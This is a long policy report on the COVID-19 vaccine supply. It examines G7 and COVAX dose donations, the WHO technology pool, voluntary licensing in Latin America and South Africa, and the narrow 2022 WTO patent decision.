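| "Efforts to share doses" | The Carbis Bay commitment | 100% |
| Doses delivered by the seven G7 countries | 870 million | 102% |
| Doses delivered by the G7 and all of Team Europe | 870 million | 119% |
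| Doses the G7 "made available" | 870 million | 135% |

The 102 per cent figure is the best measure of whether the G7 kept its written commitments, and the 49 per cent figure of how much of the promised vaccine had arrived.

Later deliveries can't have raised the share of pledged doses delivered from 49 per cent to close to 100. The donors still owed 1.07 billion doses in June 2022, and COVAX delivered about 445 million more from all sources between then and October 2023, based on totals from UNICEF UK and Gavi. If all of these had come from the donors in Oxfam's table, the share would have risen to 70 per cent, plus whatever they gave outside COVAX. The missing doses mattered much less by mid-June 2022. COVAX had stopped asking for donations by then because there was enough vaccine on the market to give every adult and adolescent in the world three doses.

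### Late, close to expiry and sometimes spoken for

In December 2020, COVAX asked donors for safe and effective vaccines early in 2021, in large and predictable quantities. The doses were to come straight from the factory, with no conditions about who should get them.

Donors largely ignored the request for early doses. In June 2021 Seth Berkley of Gavi urged them to give before the end of September, while supply was shortest, since COVAX expected plenty from its own contracts after that. But most rich countries waited until they had largely met the demand for two doses per adult at home. By October donors had delivered less than 10 per cent of the 1.35 billion doses they had pledged, according to Storeng and colleagues. (Other scores from that autumn are slightly kinder. Berkley put the figure at 16.7 per cent of pledges to COVAX, and Oxfam Canada's *Pharmaceutical companies and rich nations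 delivering just one in seven doses promised* gives 14 per cent for the G7 and Team Europe.)

By mid-November, donors had sent COVAX fewer than 272 million doses, less than half of the year's total. The rest arrived in the last six weeks of the year.

The G7 nevertheless seems to have met its aim of delivering half of the 870 million doses, or 435 million, by the end of the year. Donors worldwide delivered 776 million doses in 2021, inside and outside COVAX. The United States gave 41 per cent of these and Germany 11 per cent, or about 400 million between them. Britain had delivered 22 per cent of its pledge and France 37 per cent, which probably made up the rest of the 435 million. The aim set no deadline before 31 December, so donors could easily leave deliveries until late in the year. Britain's schedule also put most of its doses late, with 5 million due by September, a total of 30 million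 by the end of the year and the remaining 70 million in 2022. At the time of the summit, Krishna Udayakumar, who directs a global health centre at Duke University, warned that the pledges seemed to leave most of the doses until last.

Some countries did better. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden delivered everything they had committed for 2021.

Many of the doses were also close to expiry. Tedros said that two thirds had less than three months of shelf life left. In that time a health ministry had to clear the vaccine through customs, move it to the provinces, announce a campaign and find people willing to come. COVAX said in December that most donations had come ad hoc and with little notice, which made campaigns very hard to plan. A UNICEF official told the European Parliament that countries turned down more than 100 million doses in that month alone, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

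Refusing donated doses could be awkward. Gavi employees who worked with recipient countries told Cooper and colleagues that they felt pressure to get donations accepted even where there was little demand. Others in the COVAX office dispute this and say practice improved. Either way, all the scores above that use deliveries count a dose as delivered even if it expires in a warehouse in Malawi.

Donors were only partly to blame for the delay. The American and German governments complained publicly that manufacturers put legal, logistical and bureaucratic obstacles in the way of donations. The companies themselves appear to have donated nothing to COVAX in 2021.

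Donors also often set conditions on who received their doses. In 2021 they sent 30 per cent of their doses directly to countries of their choice. China, India and Russia gave nothing through COVAX, and Russia gave mainly to Belarus, Syria and Kyrgyzstan. Portugal sent 36 per cent of its donated doses directly to former colonies in Africa. Japan had given the COVAX AMC over a billion dollars but sent most of its doses directly to South-East Asia. Germany, France, Italy and Canada sent more than 90 per cent of theirs through COVAX. COVAX eventually let donors earmark the doses they gave through it as well, so a donor's preference could override allocation by population or need.

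Earmarking probably did less damage than late delivery, because a directly donated dose still protected somebody, as Chinese vaccine did in Bangladesh. COVAX's own allocation was also an imperfect guide to need, since it didn't account for existing vaccination coverage for most of 2021.

### Surplus vaccine in the aid accounts

Governments report their foreign aid under rules set by members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In February 2022 the members agreed that a donor could count each donated vaccine dose as 6.72 dollars of aid. The University of Oslo points out that some donors had paid less. A government that had bought a vaccine for 3 dollars a dose could report more than twice what it had spent.

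The rule matters most to governments that plan their aid as a fixed sum. If one of them donates 10 million doses it no longer needs, it can report 67 million dollars of aid and cut the same amount from schools or malaria programmes without missing its target. The recipients would lose money they could use and receive vaccine the donor might otherwise have thrown away.

The price of 6.72 dollars a dose was a plausible estimate of what a recipient would have had to pay during the shortage, since COVAX paid an average of 5.79 dollars in 2021. But it was far too high for a dose that arrived in 2022 with a few weeks of shelf life left.

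COVAX's fundraising total also counted donated doses that had not arrived. Cooper and colleagues report that the COVAX AMC had raised 15.5 billion dollars by the end of 2021, including doses donated that year, which they value at more than 5 billion. At COVAX's average price, 5 billion dollars corresponds to roughly 900 million doses, which is the number donated on paper. The 470 million that had arrived would have been worth about 2.7 billion.

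### The American order from Pfizer

The largest donation differed from the others because the donor ordered it for other countries from the start. On the eve of the Carbis Bay summit, the United States agreed to buy 500 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech and give them to the 92 funded economies and the African Union. It paid a not-for-profit price instead of the $19.50 a dose in its first Pfizer contract, according to Axios' *U.S. to buy 500 million Pfizer doses to share with the world* (2021). A second order in September brought the total to a billion.

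The companies sold the doses to the American government, which gave them to the recipients, and the parties described this in different ways. Pfizer announced that it would provide doses to the government, which would donate them. Gavi (2021) said that the United States would procure them "on behalf of the COVAX Facility", which suggests pooled buying with American money. Cooper and colleagues call it a "purchase/donation". The companies also counted the first 500 million doses towards their own pledge of 2 billion for poorer countries, so adding the American pledge to Pfizer's counts those doses twice.

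Deliveries began in August 2021, and the order was one of the main reasons COVAX's supply improved late that year. Because the doses came new from the factory, recipients also avoided some of the problems with other countries' unused doses. But only 200 million of the billion doses were due in 2021, and the rest were due in 2022, after the shortage had ended.

The advocacy group Public Citizen reported that American deliveries of all kinds had reached 474 million doses by the end of February 2022, at a recent rate of about 60 million a month. It calculated that the government would need to deliver 90 million a month to meet its target of 1.1 billion by the end of September. The rate seems to have fallen instead. Airfinity's figure for 9 June is only 77 million higher, or about 23 million more a month. The two counts may use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large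 slowdown. Falling demand was probably the main cause. Aidspan's *The United States reports on its COVID-19 vaccination efforts* describes an official American review that found the same shift, from too few doses early on to too few people willing to take them later.

### Does giving have to wait for a surplus?

Most of the record suggests that governments give vaccine away only when they have more than they want. Storeng and colleagues note that donors often gave away only doses that had become redundant because their own citizens refused them, worried about their safety or already had enough. Governments had over-ordered in 2020, which made such a surplus almost inevitable. Many surplus doses were still wasted. The United States discarded more than 82 million doses between December 2020 and mid-May 2022, according to Global News. Britain and Japan together had delivered fewer than that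 abroad by June 2022. Some of this waste was unavoidable, because a nurse who opens a multi-dose vial for one patient may have to throw the rest away.

The Pfizer order looks like a counterexample, because the United States bought those doses to give away rather than donating a surplus. The first of them reached other countries while vaccine was still scarce there. This shows that a rich government can pay for new production and send it straight abroad, without waiting until it has doses to spare.

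However, by the time the United States placed the order in June 2021, it had fully vaccinated nearly half its people and bought enough vaccine for the rest. Donating 200 million Pfizer doses later that year cost it money, but no American had to wait longer for an injection. An order on the same terms in December 2020 would have been a much harder decision, because Pfizer could have filled it only by delaying deliveries to Americans or other customers.

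A few governments donated doses while their own people were short of them. France made its first small donation when most French adults were still waiting for a vaccine. India's donations in early 2021 are the best evidence that a country can share before it has a surplus, though they ended once the second wave filled its hospitals.

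## Voluntary licensing: the WHO technology pool and the licences that were granted

A government that donates vaccine doses has fewer for its own people, but a company that lets another factory make its vaccine can add to the total supply, as long as the new factory doesn't take scarce ingredients from the old ones. In May 2020, before any vaccine existed, WHO and Costa Rica asked companies to do this through a common pool. No vaccine doses are known to have come from the pool. Licences that companies granted on their own terms led to more than a billion doses, most of them made by the Serum Institute of India.

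### What a licence can contain

In a voluntary licence, a patent holder chooses, at a minimum, not to sue the new maker. The licence may also come with technology transfer, which means teaching the process and supplying things such as cell lines and test data. It usually states where the new maker may sell, and a factory licensed to sell only in its own country can't supply neighbouring ones.

Vaccine companies often hired contract manufacturers instead of granting licences. A contract manufacturer also learns some or all of the process, but the patent holder owns the output and decides who gets it. Aspen's plant in South Africa was working under such a contract when its doses went to Europe.

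### The pool and the companies that stayed out

The COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) opened on 29 May 2020 with the support of 30 countries. The United States, Britain and China were not among them, according to BioCentury's *WHO launches COVID-19 patent pool into headwinds* (2020). More countries joined later, and WHO's published list includes Belgium and the Netherlands, which had vaccine factories, but not Germany, Switzerland, India or Russia. C-TAP therefore lacked the backing of most governments with influence over vaccine makers.

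A company or laboratory would contribute by licensing its technology to the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP), a UN-backed body that already handled licences for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C drugs. The MPP would then grant sublicences to qualified manufacturers. Contributors were meant to share production specifications, data and the files regulators need, as well as patent rights (Hochberger, 2022, *Make pooling work to end pandemics*). They could charge royalties. WHO wanted licences that covered the whole world but was willing to negotiate on territory.

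The day before the launch, drug company executives discussed the pool at an industry briefing. Albert Bourla of Pfizer called it "nonsense" and "dangerous", and objected to anyone taking companies' intellectual property, according to LSIPR's *Big pharma pushes back against WHO patent pool*. The pool was voluntary, so it could not take any company's intellectual property. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca said he hadn't heard of it. Emma Walmsley of GlaxoSmithKline said intellectual property was not a significant barrier to access, according to Williams's *Pharma CEOs Slam WHO’s Patent Sharing Pool for COVID-19 Products*.

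The industry federation gave more considered reasons. IFPMA (2020) objected to the suggestion that patents stood in the way of access, and argued that a standard worldwide licence would ignore differences between products and countries. Its members preferred to negotiate case by case, as they had with the MPP for years. The federation's head, Thomas Cueni, added that know-how mattered more than patents for vaccines. This was a good point, but hardly a reason to stay out of C-TAP. As the campaign group KEI replied in *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19 Pool*, C-TAP's proposal covered know-how, data and cell lines.

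Companies also had a commercial reason to refuse. Hochberger found that they expected to make little money from worldwide, royalty-free licences, especially in rich countries.

### What C-TAP received

The first contribution came 18 months after the launch.

| Date | Contributor | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | CSIC, Spain's national research council | Antibody test |
| May 2022 | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 11 technologies, including three early vaccine candidates |
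| August 2023 | CSIC | Vaccine candidate |
| August 2023 | Medigen, a Taiwanese company | Vaccine in use since 2021 |
| August 2023 | University of Chile | Antibody test |

The dates and contents come mainly from Anderson (2023), *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company*, and from the Medicines Patent Pool's announcements (2022, 2023). WHO's *Medigen License to C-TAP* dates the signing of the Medigen licence to July 2023. The contributions total 15 technologies, which matches Chebet's figure.

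Medigen's licence was the only one for a finished vaccine, and it came more than a year after the world had a surplus of doses. People in seven countries had received over three million doses of the vaccine before Medigen signed the licence. In August 2026 the Medicines Patent Pool was still inviting developers to apply for a sublicence. Nobody has reported a vaccine dose made under any C-TAP licence, so C-TAP almost certainly added nothing to the vaccine supply.

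Even a willing manufacturer would have struggled to turn some of the other contributions into doses. The NIH licences covered the stabilised spike protein used in existing COVID-19 vaccines, but permission to use that design doesn't give a manufacturer the know-how to make Moderna's product. According to the Medicines Patent Pool, the CSIC vaccine licence excludes any know-how held by the firm Biofabri.

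Hochberger blames much of the failure on a lack of staff and money. Three WHO employees worked on C-TAP part-time, with about ten outside consultants. Spain and Belgium together gave 3 million euros, and the health agency Unitaid gave 300,000 dollars. By comparison, the COVAX AMC had raised 15.5 billion dollars by the end of 2021. Wemos, the Dutch health group that commissioned the study, supports technology pooling, and its funding came from the People's Vaccine Alliance, which campaigns for it. But even the group's interviewees described C-TAP's progress as slow.

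With more staff, C-TAP might have completed some of the deals that fell through. It held talks about Corbevax, a vaccine from Texas Children's Hospital, and about one of Cuba's vaccines, but neither led to a licence. It hesitated to accept products that regulators had not yet approved. Another developer lost interest in C-TAP once its vaccine won approval, presumably because it then had better offers. A voluntary pool is likely to have this problem whatever its budget, because the developers most eager to join are often those with few other offers for their products.

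A bigger office seems much less likely to have persuaded Pfizer or Moderna. The governments paying for their vaccines might have persuaded them by making a licence to C-TAP a condition of the early contracts, when the companies still wanted public money or guaranteed sales. Hochberger reports that C-TAP did not press governments to do this during the negotiations.

In January 2024 WHO announced a successor, the Health Technology Access Programme, according to an agreement published by the Medicines Patent Pool (2025). Ward (2024) explains in *WHO Health Technology Access Program (HTAP)* that it covers diseases other than COVID-19 and has absorbed WHO's separate project on mRNA vaccines. Its staff choose priority technologies and look for partners to develop and make them. One of its main activities is helping manufacturers in poorer countries make rapid tests with technology from the South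 Korean company SD Biosensor. The programme still needs the consent of each technology's owner.

### AstraZeneca's partners in Latin America

AstraZeneca stayed out of C-TAP but shared its vaccine more widely than most of its competitors. Oxford University and the company planned from the start for partners around the world to make it, including some in poorer countries that would produce the whole vaccine. Oxford and AstraZeneca also promised to sell it without profit during the pandemic. Besides the Serum Institute, the partners included firms in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico. *Technology Transfer for Production of COVID-19 Vaccines in Latin America* (Shadlen) examines the experience of these Latin American firms.

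Vaccine production has two main stages. A factory first makes the drug substance, the active part of the vaccine. The same factory or another one then formulates it and puts it into sterile vials, a stage called fill-finish. Fill-finish is easier to learn, but a plant that does only fill-finish depends on other manufacturers for the drug substance.

Two Brazilian public institutes made agreements in June 2020 that were supposed to lead to full local production. The Butantan Institute, owned by the state of São Paulo, agreed to bottle Sinovac's vaccine and later make the drug substance. Bio-Manguinhos, the vaccine laboratory of the federal health institute Fiocruz, made a similar agreement with AstraZeneca. Butantan bottled large quantities of imported vaccine and began building a plant for the drug substance, but never started producing it.

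Brazil's deal with AstraZeneca cost about 360 million dollars and covered at least 100 million doses and the right to produce the vaccine, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca bumps up vaccine deal with Brazil to $360M with more doses*. That is at most 3.60 dollars a dose, including the technology. Brazil took a risk by paying early, since its first order, 30.4 million doses for 127 million dollars, was to be produced before the trials ended, according to Fiocruz's *Covid-19*.

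The vaccine supplied more than half of the doses given in Brazil at the height of the pandemic, as Ziegler (2023), in *COVID-19*, reports. Ziegler also credits Fiocruz with making the entire vaccine in Brazil. Both statements are true, but they refer to different periods:

| Date | Step at Bio-Manguinhos |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Preliminary agreement with AstraZeneca |
| September 2020 | Contract for the drug substance and the technology |
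| Early 2021 | Bottling waits for late drug substance from China |
| June 2021 | AstraZeneca's cell lines arrive |
| January 2022 | Brazil's regulator approves the local drug substance |
| February 2022 | First fully Brazilian batch reaches the health ministry |

All the doses that Bio-Manguinhos supplied in 2021 therefore contained imported drug substance. When the Chinese shipments were late, Brazil bought finished doses from the Serum Institute, and *The COVID-19 Vaccination Strategy in Brazil* records 2 million arriving on 22 January 2021. Bottling vaccine at home gave Brazil many doses during the shortage. Brazil learned to make the drug substance too late to add to that supply, though the knowledge may help in the next pandemic.

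Bio-Manguinhos was a licensee, so it sold its vaccine directly to the health ministry and paid AstraZeneca a royalty. AstraZeneca's terms still restricted what Bio-Manguinhos could do with the vaccine it made.

AstraZeneca's other Latin American partners worked as contract manufacturers. In August 2020 the company arranged for mAbxience, an Argentine firm, to make the drug substance and for Liomont, in Mexico, to bottle it for the rest of the region. The Mexican businessman Carlos Slim's foundation provided funding. The partners planned to make 150 to 250 million doses but had delivered only 70 million by the end of 2021.

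The Argentine half went well, and Liomont had drug substance from mAbxience by January 2021, five months after the announcement. But Liomont then had to wait for certification of its new plant, and for filters and pumps that American suppliers were sending to their own government's contractors first. The first doses arrived at the end of May instead of April. Shadlen thinks this short delay had enormous consequences, because deaths in the region were rising fast.

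Argentines couldn't get the vaccine whose drug substance mAbxience was making at a local factory, and protesters outside demanded that the substance stay in the country for another Argentine firm to bottle. Seizing it would probably have gained the government nothing for months, because no other Argentine firm knew how to bottle this vaccine, and without AstraZeneca's help the bottled vaccine would have needed its own clinical trials. AstraZeneca sent some of the drug substance to an American plant whose staff it had already trained. India's halt on Serum's exports, by contrast, had an immediate effect because Serum already made the whole vaccine.

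Patents seem to have mattered very little here. Shadlen found no patents on AstraZeneca's vaccine, granted or pending, in Argentina or Brazil. Local manufacturers said in interviews that they could not have made COVID-19 vaccines on their own even without patents. The interviews alone would be weak evidence, since these firms had partnerships to protect and any companies deterred by patents would not have been among them. The absence of patents is stronger evidence, because any firm in either country was apparently free to copy the vaccine and none did.

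### Why pills are easier to copy

Companies were more willing to license COVID-19 pills than vaccines. In October 2021 Merck licensed its antiviral molnupiravir to the MPP for 105 countries, and in November Pfizer licensed its pill Paxlovid for 95 countries with about 53 per cent of the world's population. In an interview that week, Bourla explained why he thought a similar approach wouldn't work for Pfizer's vaccine (DeArment, 2021, *Pfizer's Bourla On Paxlovid Patent Deal*).

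The difference has a sound technical reason. The active ingredient of an antiviral pill is a small molecule with a known structure, so a competent chemist can make it by a different route and check that the result is the same substance. Regulators normally approve a copy once its maker shows that it contains the same ingredient and reaches the same level in the blood, which takes a small study in healthy volunteers. A vaccine is much larger and more variable, so regulators judge the production process as well as the product. A new maker working without the original company's help generally has to run its own clinical trials.

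A generic drug maker therefore mainly needs permission to use the patents. In the 2000s, Indian firms supplied poor countries with cheap HIV drugs without help from the companies that had invented them, because the Indian firms faced few patents and a simple approval process.

The pill licences also had limits. Pfizer's excluded Brazil and China, among others, so generic firms could not sell their cheap versions there. WHO did not approve the first generic version of Paxlovid until December 2022, 13 months after the licence. So even for a pill, a licence granted mid-pandemic takes about a year to be of much use.

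### Moderna's patents and the programme at Afrigen

On 8 October 2020 Moderna announced that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic against anyone making vaccines to fight it. No other large vaccine company offered as much. No copy of Moderna's vaccine reached the market, although it was one of the most effective in the world, which suggests that patents were not the main obstacle.

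Moderna had pledged not to sue over its vaccine patents, but it did not share its manufacturing process. Patents and published papers describe the vaccine's genetic sequence and general design but leave out much of what a factory needs, such as how to enclose the fragile mRNA in tiny droplets of fat, consistently and in huge volumes. The pledge also had no fixed end date, so a firm that spent two years building a plant couldn't know whether it would still have permission when the plant opened. In March 2022 Moderna replaced the pledge with a permanent one covering only the 92 economies funded through COVAX. Five months later it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for patent infringement.

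In June 2021 WHO tried to get the process another way, by choosing Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine based on Moderna's and teach other manufacturers how to make it. Moderna declined to help, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information, and they had made the vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022. Progress towards an approved product was far slower. According to Shadlen, WHO later thought the first approval for human use might come in 2024, three years after the programme began.

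Bio-Manguinhos got from cell lines to an approved drug substance in about seven months. Comparing it with Afrigen exaggerates the value of having a company share its know-how, because Bio-Manguinhos was an experienced vaccine maker with a suitable plant, while Afrigen was small and working with a newer technology. Still, much of the difference surely came from Moderna's refusal to help. Afrigen had to discover by experiment things that Moderna's engineers already knew, and its vaccine would need new trials.

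By May 2026 the programme had 15 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries. WHO describes plans for research groups working on eight targets, including vaccines for dengue, influenza and leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, but does not mention an approved vaccine. The programme now sensibly aims to give the factories products they can sell between pandemics, so that they are still open and staffed when the next one starts. But it added nothing to the supply of COVID-19 vaccine during the shortage.

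### Was there spare factory capacity?

The companies argued that wider licensing would achieve little because inexperienced makers would produce unsafe vaccine, new plants would compete for scarce inputs, and firms able to make the vaccines were already doing so.

Industry groups raised the safety objection against the proposed patent waiver in May 2021 (Eglovitch, 2021, *Pharma groups slam US decision to support COVID-19 vaccine patent waivers*). The objection is reasonable for a factory that copies a vaccine without help, but much weaker for a licence under which the original company can train the staff and check the product. Experience in a rich country did not guarantee quality either, since Johnson & Johnson's American contractor contaminated the company's vaccine.

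The argument about inputs is stronger, at least for early 2021. Liomont had a plant, a contract and a supply of drug substance, but couldn't get filters. Shadlen thinks another bottling firm in Argentina would probably have run into the same shortage. More licences at that point might only have left more firms waiting for filters.

In the dispute over idle plants, the companies and their critics mean different things by "able". The companies mean firms that already met international standards, and Cooper and colleagues found that nearly all of those were busy. A Gates Foundation officer told Hochberger that no mRNA factories were lying idle for want of a licence. Critics point to factories that could have become able. A government survey in 2021 found seven Argentine firms that made the active ingredients of injectable biological drugs and could have contributed to vaccine production. Bio-Manguinhos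 adapted a plant equipped to make interferon, a protein drug, and would not have counted as a qualified producer of AstraZeneca's vaccine before AstraZeneca taught it how to make it.

Spare capacity varied by vaccine. Bio-Manguinhos found that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines would require new facilities and skills, and that Sinovac's needed a high-security laboratory that would have taken over a year to build. AstraZeneca's suited equipment Bio-Manguinhos already had. So the companies' argument is fairly convincing for mRNA vaccines in 2021, but weaker for vaccines like AstraZeneca's and for protein-based vaccines, which several Latin American firms had the skills to make.

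A developer's willingness to license was not always enough to establish local production. The inventors of Corbevax, a protein-based vaccine developed at Texas Children's Hospital, offered their technology widely, but nobody in Latin America produced it. Shadlen suggests that the hospital lacked the resources to teach many partners at once. Russia announced production deals for Sputnik V in several Latin American countries, yet about 95 per cent of the drug substance came from Russia.

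The companies' case is weakest for Johnson & Johnson. Its vaccine used the same kind of technology as AstraZeneca's, and it already had a large business in Latin America. But it made the drug substance only in the Netherlands and the United States, and had no production partner in the region. Bio-Manguinhos talked to Johnson & Johnson in 2020 but chose AstraZeneca, partly because AstraZeneca was more willing to teach it the full process. União Química, a private Brazilian firm, also reported talks with Johnson & Johnson. It could make 8 million doses a month of Sputnik V, a vaccine of the same type, but Brazil's regulator allowed only limited use of Sputnik, and much of that capacity probably went unused. Because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine required only one dose, the same output would have covered 8 million people a month, though União Química would first have needed regulatory approval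 and several months of training.

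## Waiving patents: the 2022 WTO decision

A voluntary licence requires the company's consent. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let governments do without that consent for everything used against COVID-19. After arguing for 20 months, WTO members agreed on a much narrower measure, the Ministerial Decision of 17 June 2022. It waives very little, although people often call it the TRIPS waiver.

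### Waivers and compulsory licences

TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, has required most members to protect patents, copyright and trade secrets since 1995. If a government breaks the agreement, another member can bring a case before a WTO panel. A waiver suspends an obligation, so no member can bring a case over that obligation while the waiver lasts. Patents exist under national law, so a waiver does not cancel them, and a government that wanted a local factory to copy a vaccine would still have to override the patent at home.

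Governments can do that without a waiver, by granting a compulsory licence under Article 31 of TRIPS. *World Trade Organization* (Akhtar, 2022), a report for the US Congress, lists the main conditions. The manufacturer must first have sought a licence on reasonable commercial terms, the patent owner must receive adequate payment, and production must mainly supply the home market. In a national emergency, the government can skip the negotiation.

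Most governments could therefore already override vaccine patents for their own people in 2020. The United States did so by letting Moderna use other owners' patents under a compulsory licence, according to KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022). The least developed countries, 35 of which belonged to the WTO in 2022, had even more freedom, because WTO members have excused them from protecting pharmaceutical patents until 2033. Bangladesh, for example, had no WTO duty to enforce a patent on any vaccine.

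### The limit on exports

Article 31(f) requires a compulsory licence to be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". In practice, more than half of the output has to stay in the country.

KEI points out that the rule harms small countries most. India could make 2 billion doses under a compulsory licence, export 900 million and still comply. A country of 5 million people that needs 10 million doses must export fewer than 10 million, so its factory would have to make fewer than 20 million in total, which is probably too few to justify building it.

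There are some ways around the limit. It does not apply when the licence is a remedy for anti-competitive behaviour, such as excessive pricing. A court can also let an infringing manufacturer continue and order it to pay royalties, even if it exports everything it makes. KEI says governments have used these two routes far more than any other.

The official export route is Article 31bis, which began as a temporary measure in 2003 and became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017. WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) sets out the procedure:

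1. The importing country tells the WTO that it intends to use the system. Least developed countries can skip this.
2. It names the product and the quantity it needs, explains how it knows that it can't make enough itself, and grants its own licence if the product has a patent there.
3. The exporting country grants a compulsory licence for that order and reports the terms.
4. Before each shipment, a public website must show the quantity, the destination and the features that distinguish the product from the original.

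No WTO body has to approve these steps, but each new order starts the process again. KEI, which has worked on several attempts, describes a deadlock in which importing countries would not notify the WTO until they had a committed supplier, while suppliers could not get their own governments to act until the importing country had notified. The notices also involve trade and foreign ministries, which gives the United States and European governments more chances to press for the order to be dropped.

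Countries have completed the procedure only once. In July 2007 Rwanda gave notice that it wanted 260,000 packs of a combination AIDS drug. That October Canada notified the WTO that it had licensed the generic firm Apotex to make the drug, and the first shipment left in September 2008, 14 months after Rwanda's notice. Apotex said it would never try again, although KEI blames much of the trouble on Canadian law and how Canada administered it.

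Bolivia tried the same route for COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2021 it notified the WTO that it needed 15 million doses, which the Canadian firm Biolyse Pharma proposed to make using Johnson & Johnson's patented technology. Canada had apparently not approved the licence by August 2022, and the WTO's records to the end of 2025 contain no Canadian notice for the order.

### Twenty months of narrowing

The proposal of 2 October 2020 would have suspended the TRIPS obligations on patents, copyright, industrial designs and "undisclosed information", which includes trade secrets and the trial data that companies give to regulators. KEI counts 40 articles of the agreement that it would have suspended. The waiver would have lasted until vaccination was widespread and most of the world's population was immune, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss TRIPS waiver, LDC transition period and green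 tech role*.

More than 100 countries came to support the idea. Opponents, including the European Union, Switzerland and Britain, feared that it would discourage companies from developing new medicines and lead to poor-quality products.

On 5 May 2021 the Biden administration announced it would support a waiver for vaccines, breaking with the long American policy of seeking stronger intellectual property rules. Later that month India, South Africa and 60 other countries submitted a revised proposal. It limited the waiver to an initial period of three years but still covered tests, treatments, protective equipment and the materials to make them.

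The EU wanted fewer export restrictions and easier use of compulsory licences. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* traces the core of the final text to an EU counter-proposal of October 2021. That proposal shifted the talks from suspending large parts of TRIPS, as India and South Africa had asked, to adjusting the conditions of an exception that TRIPS already contained.

Trade ministers had planned to decide on the waiver in late 2021, but the WTO postponed their conference when the Omicron variant appeared. In March 2022 the United States, the EU, India and South Africa agreed on a compromise that covered only patents on vaccines.

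The draft left open whether China could use the waiver. The United States wanted to exclude China, and one option in the draft excluded any developing country that had supplied more than a tenth of the world's vaccine exports in 2021. China objected to language aimed at it. On 10 May 2022 it offered not to use the waiver if the text made all developing countries eligible and only encouraged vaccine exporters to opt out. The final decision closely follows that proposal.

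| Date | Proposal | Obligations affected | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | India and South Africa | Patents, copyright, designs, undisclosed information | Everything used against COVID-19 |
| May 2021 | United States | Intellectual property, not specified further | Vaccines |
| May 2021 | India, South Africa and 60 others | The same as in October 2020 | Everything used against COVID-19 |
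| March 2022 | The four-party compromise | Patents | Vaccines |
| June 2022 | The 2022 Decision | The export limit on compulsory licences | Vaccines |

KEI calls the decision "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver". Legal scholars largely agree. Rutschman (2022), in *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)*, describes it as a set of clarifications plus one temporary change to the export rule. The *Position Statement of 5 July 2022 on the Decision of the WTO* (2022) from SIPLA, a Max Planck Institute project, also finds that the decision lifts one limitation but otherwise doesn't substantively change the law.

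### What the Decision changed

The text itself, WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), is nine paragraphs long. It covers patents on vaccines and on the ingredients and processes needed to make them. Here are its main terms beside the ordinary rules:

| Subject | Ordinary rule | Under the Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any WTO member | Developing countries, though those already able to make COVID-19 vaccines should preferably opt out |
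| Form of authorisation | Depends on national law | Any legal instrument, including an emergency decree |
| Negotiating with the owner first | Required, except in an emergency | Not required |
| Exports | Less than half of output, unless Article 31bis or another exception applies | Any share of output, to other eligible countries |
| Re-export by the buyer | Reasonable measures to prevent it under Article 31bis | All reasonable efforts to prevent it, with a humanitarian exception |
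| Payment to the owner | Adequate, considering the licence's economic value | Adequate, but may reflect a humanitarian, non-profit purpose |
| Trial data | Protected against unfair commercial use | The same, but the protection does not prevent rapid approval |
| Notifying the WTO | Before shipment under Article 31bis | As soon as possible after the authorisation |
| Duration | Permanent | Five years, to 17 June 2027 |

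The export rule is the only clear legal change. A pandemic already counted as an emergency, so governments did not need new permission to skip negotiations. The clause on legal instruments could reassure a government that has no compulsory licensing law. James Love of KEI thinks the clause on payment will help national authorities too, because it refers them to WHO payment guidelines, which Love wrote.

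The clause on trial data is less useful than it sounds. It lets a regulator approve a vaccine quickly without breaking TRIPS, but a factory working without the original company's help would generally still have to run its own trials.

The eligibility rule removes much of the export clause's benefit. Both the exporting and the importing country must be developing countries, a status that WTO members declare for themselves. Canada is not a developing country, so Bolivia could not have used the Decision for its order from Biolyse. That was the only COVID-19 vaccine order that any country had notified to the WTO under Article 31bis.

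China's promise not to use the decision excluded another large producer. KEI calls it astonishing that a trade organisation would keep enforcing export limits on most of the leading vaccine-making countries. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, seemed to defend the exclusion as a way to encourage new factories in Africa and elsewhere. That was a slow way to address a vaccine shortage, though it might make sense as industrial policy.

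### An order for a neighbour

Suppose two developing countries, Coastland and Highland, want a vaccine that is patented in both and takes two doses per person. Neither is a least developed country. Coastland has 10 million people, so it needs 20 million doses, and its factory can make 60 million a year. Highland has 25 million people, so it needs 50 million doses, but it has no factory. Assume also that the factory's staff already know how to make the vaccine, although in reality acquiring that knowledge is the hard part.

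| In the first year | Ordinary compulsory licence | Article 31bis | The Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for Coastland | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Doses for Highland | Just under 20 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Unused capacity | Just over 20 million | None | None |
| Notices to the WTO before shipping | None | From both countries | None |

Under an ordinary licence, Coastland has to leave a third of its factory idle while most Highlanders go without vaccine. Article 31bis removes that limit and in theory gets Highland as many doses as the Decision does, but the Decision takes less time and paperwork. Under the Decision, Coastland's government can issue a decree, start shipping and inform the WTO afterwards. Highland still has to authorise the imports under its own patent law, but it does not have to prove that it lacks a factory or say in advance exactly how many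 doses it will buy.

How much time this saves depends on how quickly the governments act. If Coastland's ministries are as slow as Canada's were with Rwanda's order, it could save many months.

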